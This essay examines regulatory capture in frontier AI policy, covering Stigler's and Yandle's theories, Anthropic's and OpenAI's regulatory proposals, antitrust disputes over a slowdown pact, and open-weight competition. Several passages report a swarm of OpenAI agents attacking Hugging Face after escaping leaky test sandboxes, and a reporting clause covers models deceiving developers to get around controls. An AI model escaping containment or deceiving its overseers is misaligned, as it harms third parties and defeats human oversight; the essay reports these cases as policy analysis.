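# Industry influence on AI regulation and the role of competition in overseeing frontier AI

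## What regulatory capture is and how frontier AI can be overseen

Frontier AI regulation is the body of rules, voluntary and legal, for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A handful of companies build those systems, hold much of the expertise that governments need to write the rules, and lobby on what the rules should contain. Critics from opposite camps therefore accuse them of regulatory capture, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines as an industry's use of its own actions to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Some of these critics would rather trust competition from startups and open-source developers. Others want stricter public rules written without the companies' drafts. A third view, opposed to both, is that the companies' own proposals are the most workable place to start.

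### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Most are large language models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the data well. They then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. "Near the limit" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers often use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of operations, often 10^26. They can also define a frontier model by what it can do or by who made it, such as a company with revenue above a certain level. The choice of definition can matter more to a small firm than anything else in the law, because it determines whether the law applies to the firm at all.

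Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. In the United States they include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, in China, are close to the frontier. Few companies train models at this scale because it requires data centres full of specialised chips.

Developers release models in two ways. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, so that customers send requests and receive only the model's answers. The company can then log what customers do, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Such models are called open-weight or, more loosely, open-source. Startups can build on them without paying a rival for every request, and researchers can study their internals. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest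 skill can train the safeguards away. A legal duty to monitor users or shut a model down is therefore routine for a company that sells access and close to impossible for one that publishes weights, even if the law applies equally to both.

### From self-regulation to licensing

Oversight of these developers can take several forms, here from the lightest to the heaviest.

- Self-regulation: companies set rules for themselves, and no public body can enforce them.
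- Disclosure duties: a law obliges developers to publish or report certain facts, such as test results or serious incidents, and leaves the safety decisions to them.
- Mandatory audits: a law obliges developers to let outsiders check their safety practices.
- Licensing: nobody may build or release a covered model without prior government permission.

Everything on this list except self-regulation is statutory oversight, meaning duties set by law and enforced by a public body or a court. Some tools, such as safety frameworks and independent evaluators, are used at every level. A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or audits its practices. Companies began using both before any legislature required them. A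 company that breaks its own framework faces bad publicity under self-regulation but could be fined under a statute.

### Regulation "acquired by the industry"

The suspicion that regulation serves the regulated got its standard form in 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

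Stigler began with the one resource a state has and a company lacks, the power to coerce. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new rivals, hurt substitutes for its product, or fix prices. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. Stigler argued that a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it, while a quota stays with the firms already there. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Voters do not stop this because they cannot vote on each quota separately. They elect representatives with wide discretion, and few people find a single quota worth a fight.

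The article also contains a test. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler fitted an equation across the states:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

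Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where roads were good. These factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, though the effect of roads was not significant for six-wheel trucks. The pattern is consistent with railroad influence but also, at least in part, with legislators weighing farmers' needs against damage to roads.

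Stigler's theory does not imply that the biggest company always wins, although people now often use it as if it did. In his account, political bargaining gives small firms more weight than they have in the market. The smallest refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil input, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. The thesis is still disputed. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) includes a "skeptical note" by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and an essay by Richard Epstein under the heading that industry "often comes second".

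Later economists studied how firms influence regulators. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theory and the evidence, uses a three-tier model in which a regulator stands between politicians and a firm that has information they lack. The politicians depend on the regulator to discover and truthfully report that information, and the firm gains if the regulator keeps quiet. The review also covers other forms of influence that don't require bribes, including revolving doors (officials who come from the industry or hope to join it), lobbying through information, threats, and pressure on committees. For AI, the obvious worry is influence through information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues for regulating frontier models, concedes that rules based on private companies' expertise may favour those companies.

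### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House price council in 1976 to review costly regulations, and expected industry to be grateful. Instead, some industry representatives feared that the reviewers would remove the rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why with a story about Sunday closing laws.

When a state bans alcohol sales on Sundays, bars and liquor stores close, and bootleggers, who sell illegally all week, become the only sellers for customers who still want a drink. Baptists campaign publicly for the ban because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. The bootleggers want it for the money and don't need to campaign. Dwight Lee notes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to win the ban. Legislators can please both groups with one vote, and regulators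 like the rule because it is simple to administer.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests costing $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that takes in $20 million. People who fear a catastrophe from AI support the law because they want the tests. The large company may support it too, because it loses little and a future competitor may give up. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. If the law covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, the startup would pay nothing and the large company would lose most of the benefit it gets from the law, although it could still hope to hurt another large company.

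In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers are separate groups, but a single frontier developer can employ people who sincerely fear its products and also profit from a rule that restricts its competitors. That profit does not show whether the rule is good. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales may reduce drinking or merely send drinkers to bootleggers, and only evidence about drinking can show which. Opponents of a rule can also have mixed motives. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, and its examples include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

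### Two directions of capture

In the kind of capture Stigler described, firms get rules made strict to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or repealed. In much of the public argument about AI, people use "capture" for both. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI governance mean only entry-barrier capture, while a majority of the 17 policy experts they interviewed worried about weak rules or none.

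In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that firms across the American economy probably now seek to weaken rules more often than to create barriers against competitors. One reason is that firms can unite more easily behind lower costs for everybody than behind a barrier that helps some of them and hurts the rest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for legal barriers against competitors in recent decades. This concession carries some weight because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, partly because it argues that many other interest groups could sway one.

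The same bill can be criticized both as an entry barrier and as corrosion. One example is a bill with preemption, the overriding of US state laws by a federal law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind national banks, and Carpenter and Moss treat this as a means of corrosion. If a federal AI law required modest audits and cancelled stricter state laws, a startup would see a new burden, while a safety campaigner would see a way for companies to escape stricter rules. The two criticisms also call for opposite remedies, since an entry barrier requires a lighter or narrower rule and corrosion requires a stronger one.

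### What counts as proof

Since every rule leaves somebody better off, a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to show that:

- there is a stated account of the public interest, open to challenge;
- policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- the industry meant to bring the shift about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

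Showing that an industry had a motive to seek a rule, or benefited from it, is not enough to prove regulatory capture. After large textile firms met a federal limit on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the limit would also explain why the firms stopped asking. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed the existing stations. A study in the same volume as Carpenter and Moss's reply found essentially no evidence that the stations were responsible. Listeners and manufacturers had also opposed widening the band.

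Useful safety rules can also burden small firms most, even if nobody intended that effect. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument, which uses the example of American drug approval, whose costs large companies bear far more easily than small innovators. When an AI company endorses a licensing bill, critics can point to the endorsement and a possible motive. To establish regulatory capture, they must also show that the bill is worse for the public than the alternative and that the endorsement helped to change the outcome.

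This test is demanding, perhaps too demanding for AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even what counts as the public interest is in dispute, and most information about industry influence is not public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they think false alarms are more common. Failure to prove capture is therefore only weak evidence that it did not happen.

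Even when capture is proven, the right response depends on how much harm it does. Moss and Carpenter express this with a formula in which B is the benefit of a rule, K is its cost, and C is the loss that capture causes. Assuming a rule is worth having when its net benefit is at least zero, capture is weak if B − K − C is zero or more and strong if it is negative. For example, a rule with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4 is still worth having if capture causes a loss of 3, but not if the loss is 7. They suspect that strong capture is rare. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would mostly leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and injury, as judges apply it case by case. Much of the disagreement is about the likely size of C, which nobody has measured for AI.

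### Timeline

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force; its duties for general-purpose models start to apply a year later.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill.
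- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower frontier law, in force from January 2026.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release, and the Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models until 1 July.
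- July 2026: Illinois enacts the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.
- December 2026: The White House announces that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord dating from September.

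## The case for building rules on the frontier companies' proposals

A law on frontier AI has to state which tests a developer must run, which incidents it must report and what an inspector may see. The frontier developers have already drafted answers, and one view is that lawmakers should start from those drafts and amend them. One can hold this view without trusting the companies, because the people who train the models know most about them, rules close to existing practice can take effect soon, and a rule that binds every frontier developer keeps careful ones from being put at a competitive disadvantage. The companies add that they would bear most of the burden.

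### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic (2026) published the most detailed draft, its Advanced AI Framework, in June. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and that also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties concern four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A covered developer would have to:

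- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that it has done so;
- publish a report on its models' overall risks at least every six months;
- publish test results, in a document called a system card, when it releases a notably more capable model;
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days;
- give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish a review.

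A government agency would enforce these duties, with fines that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. Anthropic also thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but offers lawmakers a range of options. In the main one, the agency could forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, make a developer restrict a model already in use. It could do so on four grounds: missing reports, an evaluator that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a significant risk of catastrophe remains. Under one suggested safeguard, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. The evaluator's opinion would then decide most hard cases, which would give developers an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests assigning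 highly rated evaluators at random.

The Framework does not name the agency, and its developer duties do not cover harms such as fraud or job losses. It also would not create a licensing system, since a developer could release a model without first asking permission.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plan has three steps:

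1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, including to its training processes.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. The three steps include no size threshold, numerical speed limit or penalty. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an early outline for legislation, adding risk assessments, audits and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

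On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-release model evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Euronews described this as a reversal in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). According to Nair's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (2026), OpenAI wants federal rules to cover only the top developers and to exempt startups and open-weight models.

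Days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported such a federal mandate. But supporting audits does not commit OpenAI to supporting a power to stop a model's release.

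The third request, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* of 21 September, is for international technical standards. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the work, together with other countries' AI safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas the standards could cover: how to measure the share of AI research that runs without people, when a person must step in to review it, and how to classify and report incidents. Capability benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. The standards would bind companies only if a national government wrote them into law, and OpenAI specified that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". This is compatible with its request to Congress, because a country could use the standards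 to design a compulsory evaluation.

### What developers know

A developer knows what its models did in tests, which safeguards failed, and how its own staff use versions that customers never see. This knowledge can improve the wording of a rule. Anthropic's proposal, for instance, would require a new system card when a developer releases a more capable model or a comparable model with weaker safeguards. A legislator who considered only capability would have missed the second case. Anthropic also warns that training a dangerous model may come to take fewer operations, in which case a compute threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to cover.

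One objection is that companies can use the information they provide to influence the rules, by proposing tests that their models pass and leaving out dangers they would rather not measure. Anthropic responds by proposing to open companies to inspection. Private evaluators would see the unredacted reports and could publish their disagreements, and the government would build up its own testing staff, who might eventually replace them.

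The reply is more convincing about facts than about priorities. An inspector with full access can catch a developer that misreports a test, but would still be checking mainly for four dangers that a developer selected. Lawmakers can also get much of the companies' knowledge without adopting the draft, by taking testimony or requiring disclosure. That knowledge is therefore a strong reason to consult the companies but a weaker one to let them write the first text.

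### Rules close to existing practice

Companies can comply quickly with rules that resemble what they already do. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in California's SB 53, so a developer that already complies with that law would not have to learn a new one. Speed matters to the companies' case because the technology changes faster than legislatures act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the Framework, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that by June 2026 AI models wrote most of the leading developers' software, though four years earlier they could hardly manage one sensible line of code.

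However, existing practice can have the wrong focus. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during the development and testing of unreleased models. Rules that apply at release would have come too late.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much this matters for the June Framework. The duty to publish a system card would not have applied, because it begins with general release. The duty to report an incident would apply if:

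- someone stole a model's weights or maliciously altered them;
- a catastrophic risk materialised and did harm;
- loss of control killed or injured somebody;
- a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack that helped persuade Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to call for a slowdown might not have been reportable under the rules Anthropic had proposed a month earlier. By his account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so only the deception clause could have required a report. That clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and lawyers could argue about whether it covers the attack.

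The companies have since tried to close the gap. Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, and an OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*) that the company's standards should cover incidents in test settings. Companies can revise a proposal in weeks, but Congress would have needed a second law to make the same changes. The Framework partly allows for this by having the agency review the coverage criteria every year and keep its guidance current. Lawmakers who start from a company's draft would do well to let the agency update the definition of an incident too.

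### A rule that binds rivals too

The companies' third argument is that competition punishes caution. Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to delay a model for three months of extra tests. Each delay makes an accident less likely, and this is worth $400 million to each company, since an accident would bring lawsuits and public anger on both. A company that delays alone loses $600 million of business, while its rival gains $500 million. If both delay, each loses only $100 million in postponed sales. One company's result, in millions of dollars, is then:

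| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +700 | −200 |
| Company releases | +900 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains $200 million more by releasing than by delaying. Both companies therefore release and gain nothing, although each would have gained $700 million if both had delayed. A fine of more than $200 million for skipping the tests makes delaying the better choice in both columns.

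These numbers are invented, but developers describe their own position similarly. Lawfare quotes a market leader's statement that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. OpenAI has likewise argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Companies can sometimes resist this pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported, without waiting for a common rule. But the argument is about permanent caution, which is harder to sustain than a short pause after a public embarrassment.

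A common rule protects a careful company only from the rivals it covers. An American law would not bind a developer in China, for example, which is why Amodei's plan needs its third step.

Critics object most to the possibility that the companies will agree on the common rule among themselves. An agreement between competitors to slow their products can violate antitrust law, and Amodei asked the US government either to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme in which dominant companies would set the standards for everyone. Four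 consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements.

Defenders of cooperation reply that antitrust fears may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when these are plainly beneficial, as Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests. If Miller is right, the companies need a waiver less than Amodei supposes. The logic of the table also favours a statute over a waiver, because a statute can fine a company that releases early and doesn't require competitors to agree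 on anything in private.

### Who would bear the cost

Under the Framework, the startup from the earlier example, with revenue of $20 million, would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI's preferred federal rules would exempt startups altogether. Amodei has long favored sparing smaller companies, as Lawfare noted in an analysis of earlier statements. Nair nevertheless calls OpenAI's position a "regulatory moat", arguing that only rich incumbents could afford to comply. That criticism is weak as it stands, because exempt firms would not have to comply.

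The objection is stronger when applied to companies that are close to catching up. The $1 billion spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer before it had sold anything, and such newcomers are the most able to displace an incumbent. A rule also adds costs only where it requires something a company does not already do. If embedded evaluators and risk reports cost $50 million a year, a rival without them would pay the full amount, while a developer that already has them would pay nothing extra. Rules modelled on Anthropic's practice may therefore cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

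A slowdown raises a similar problem, because if everybody slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

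Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by pointing to Anthropic's record. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that good practices spread when rivals copy them to attract staff. The second claim somewhat weakens the first, since a safety practice that helps a company recruit is partly an investment.

### Where the companies disagree

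Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on whether anyone should be able to stop a release. OpenAI published a federal blueprint in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of it by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the blueprint's evaluator could not block deployment, whereas Anthropic would let the government block or reverse it. OpenAI's September request for evaluations before release narrowed this gap, but how much depends on what would happen to a model that did badly.

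Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on antitrust. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need a waiver, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would not wait for one. On state law, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress not to override the states without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Even with such a law, the Framework would keep the override narrow and would not give companies that obeyed the federal rules immunity from state claims. OpenAI endorsed four California safety bills as a route to a national standard, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism".

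Google has been exploring a joint self-regulatory body with OpenAI and Anthropic, modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's position is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a safety head at Google DeepMind were among more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Both signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit Meta or Google.

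### Telling a sincere proposal from a self-serving one

Observers can infer a company's motives from what it gives up. The best evidence is support for a rule that would burden the company more than its rivals. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators counts in its favour because the company made it before any rival had to do the same. Its support for six-monthly risk reports is weaker evidence because it already publishes such reports.

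A company's response to bills that others wrote is also useful evidence. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It then told him that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this", a change that the AI Now Institute describes as waffling. The episode is equally consistent with wanting a weaker law and with having honest doubts about this particular text, so it proves little alone.

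Political spending and private drafts can reveal more than published principles. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that while OpenAI was endorsing state rules, its president was helping to fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that wants to preempt them. A president's personal donations are not company policy, but someone who read only OpenAI's proposals would miss them. Anthropic faced a similar comparison in October, when its draft bill leaked and set off a backlash, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

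Lawmakers could also ask each company which of its past releases its proposed rule would have delayed or stopped. If there are none, the rule would probably constrain the company little.

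## The case for relying on startups and open-source developers

Lawmakers who distrust rules drafted by frontier companies could instead try to make those companies less important. On this view, a developer is careful when its customers can leave, outsiders can examine its models and rivals will publicise its mistakes. These pressures depend on having many developers, including startups and companies that publish their models' weights.

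People who hold this view disagree about what keeps startups out. Some think large companies shut out rivals mainly by persuading governments to adopt regulations that do so, and they want governments not to regulate how models are built. The antitrust school thinks a large company can shut out rivals without the state's help by owning something they need, so its members want antitrust law and rules on access.

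### Regulating use instead of development

The "little tech" agenda comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders use the phrase for startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. They argue that dominant companies begin as startups and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot satisfy. This is entry-barrier capture, and the manifesto does not discuss corrosive capture.

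*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) turned the agenda into advice for legislators. Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, argues that someone who commits fraud with an AI model has committed fraud, whether or not the statute mentions AI. The law punishes a person who hurts somebody with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers. Legislators also placed no special duties on the protocols underlying the web and email, and held the people who used them accountable. In Perault's view, rules that classify models by the mathematics behind them would add compliance costs for startups without making criminals easier to convict. In September, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) repeated the distinction between use and development and called for keeping open source open.

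The hammer comparison fails when a model does harm before anybody uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them, so a law that punished only criminal users would not have covered the attack. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, gives an answer that fits this school when he calls such incidents "totally preventable" failures of design, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun said that the agents did what OpenAI had asked and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, leaked. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. If they are right, an obvious remedy is to make the company pay for the damage.

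The columnist Erick Erickson argues for liability in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). An audit is a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with what a product does. Erickson finds it telling that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay but left out product liability. Anthropic's June Framework is some evidence against that suspicion, because it would not give companies that obeyed the federal rules immunity from state claims.

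Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a startup with $20 million causes $1 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most 2% of their losses unless the law requires the startup to carry insurance. Liability therefore deters rich companies better than poor ones, which is a problem for anyone relying on startups.

### Objections to the companies writing the rules

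David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, criticized Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, accusing him of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Erickson reports that Sacks also said that METR, a nonprofit Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) describes a related charge he made in July, that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would hurt American startups. Two of these startups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data.

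Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, also talks of a cartel but does not oppose regulation. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez writes that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. He draws on two precedents:

- In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings and designated three firms to supply them, without publishing criteria for anyone else to qualify. The issuers of the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.
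- In 1985 European car makers obtained an exemption from competition law. They had argued that cars were complicated and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

The car makers' argument closely resembles the case for a safety waiver. The lesson of the ratings is less clear, because the regulator kept out new raters and the raters also took money from the companies they graded. More competition would have fixed the first problem but might have made the second worse, since companies could have looked for the most generous rater.

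Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said at a Reuters event in September that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Lonsdale objected to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He also called safety "a real thing" and said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. That investment makes his criticism more credible because he would profit if Anthropic entrenched itself, although his firm also backs many other technology companies.

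LeCun makes the harshest accusation, saying that Amodei has always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", in a November post quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic replies that it never sought a ban. LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which Amodei warned that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. Supporters of open weights accept this but deny that it justifies restrictions.

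### How competition could protect the public

Customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving. If a bank finds that a model leaks account details, it can switch to another supplier that has a comparable model, as long as switching is easy. Fear of losing the bank gives every supplier a reason to fix leaks early. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter signed by Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, argues that open weights make leaving easier because an organisation that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data and whatever it has built on the model. The threat of leaving is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. If a supplier's agents break into another company's computers, the supplier's customers may lose nothing and have little reason to leave.

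Open weights also let outsiders look for faults without the developer's permission. They can attack a model to find its weaknesses (red teaming), publish what they find, and build safeguards. *AI for Startups*, a joint statement by Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, calls this "real-time peer review". According to the July letter, closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter also acknowledges, though, that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, so a repair may never reach the copies already in use.

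Another danger is that everybody depends on one model, which the letter calls a single point of failure. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and it has a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. If it fails, all 100 hospitals are affected at once. If the hospitals divide equally among five models, each with the same 2% chance and each failing independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about one in 300 million. But the chance that at least one model fails rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The average number of hospitals affected is two a year in both cases.

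Variety therefore helps when the worst outcome is all the models failing together, but hurts when a single failure could be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement between this side and the frontier developers comes from having different dangers in mind. The calculation also assumes that the models fail independently, but products that Cursor and Thinking Machines built on Kimi K2.5 could share its flaws, so five brands may not represent five independent models.

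Rivals have a reason to expose each other's faults. For example, LeCun, who has the expertise to judge and his own company to promote, called OpenAI's sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed." Such criticism depends on the facts being public. A rival also gains by exaggerating, so customers need some way to check its claims.

The last mechanism is political. When one or two companies hold most of the expertise, a legislator who hears that a test is unworkable has nobody else to ask. With twenty developers, some would contradict a self-serving claim. However, competitors can lobby together when they want the same thing. The July letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open models had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Moss and Carpenter observe that firms unite more easily to seek lower costs than to seek barriers to entry. A crowded market would therefore probably protect better against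 rules that shut out newcomers than against rules too weak to protect the public.

### Windsurf and the startups that depend on their rivals

The antitrust school's best evidence concerns startups that build applications on another company's model. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, explain that a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so application developers usually buy access to one instead. These payments passed $37 billion in 2025, triple the 2024 total. In the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains startups, nine in ten companies were built around AI, and nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

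All three suppliers also sell applications. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes software on a user's instructions). A startup with a competing coding agent may therefore pay Anthropic for each request it sends while competing with it for customers.

Windsurf was such a startup. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy it, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was becoming tied to a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a dominant supplier using a kill switch against a competitor.

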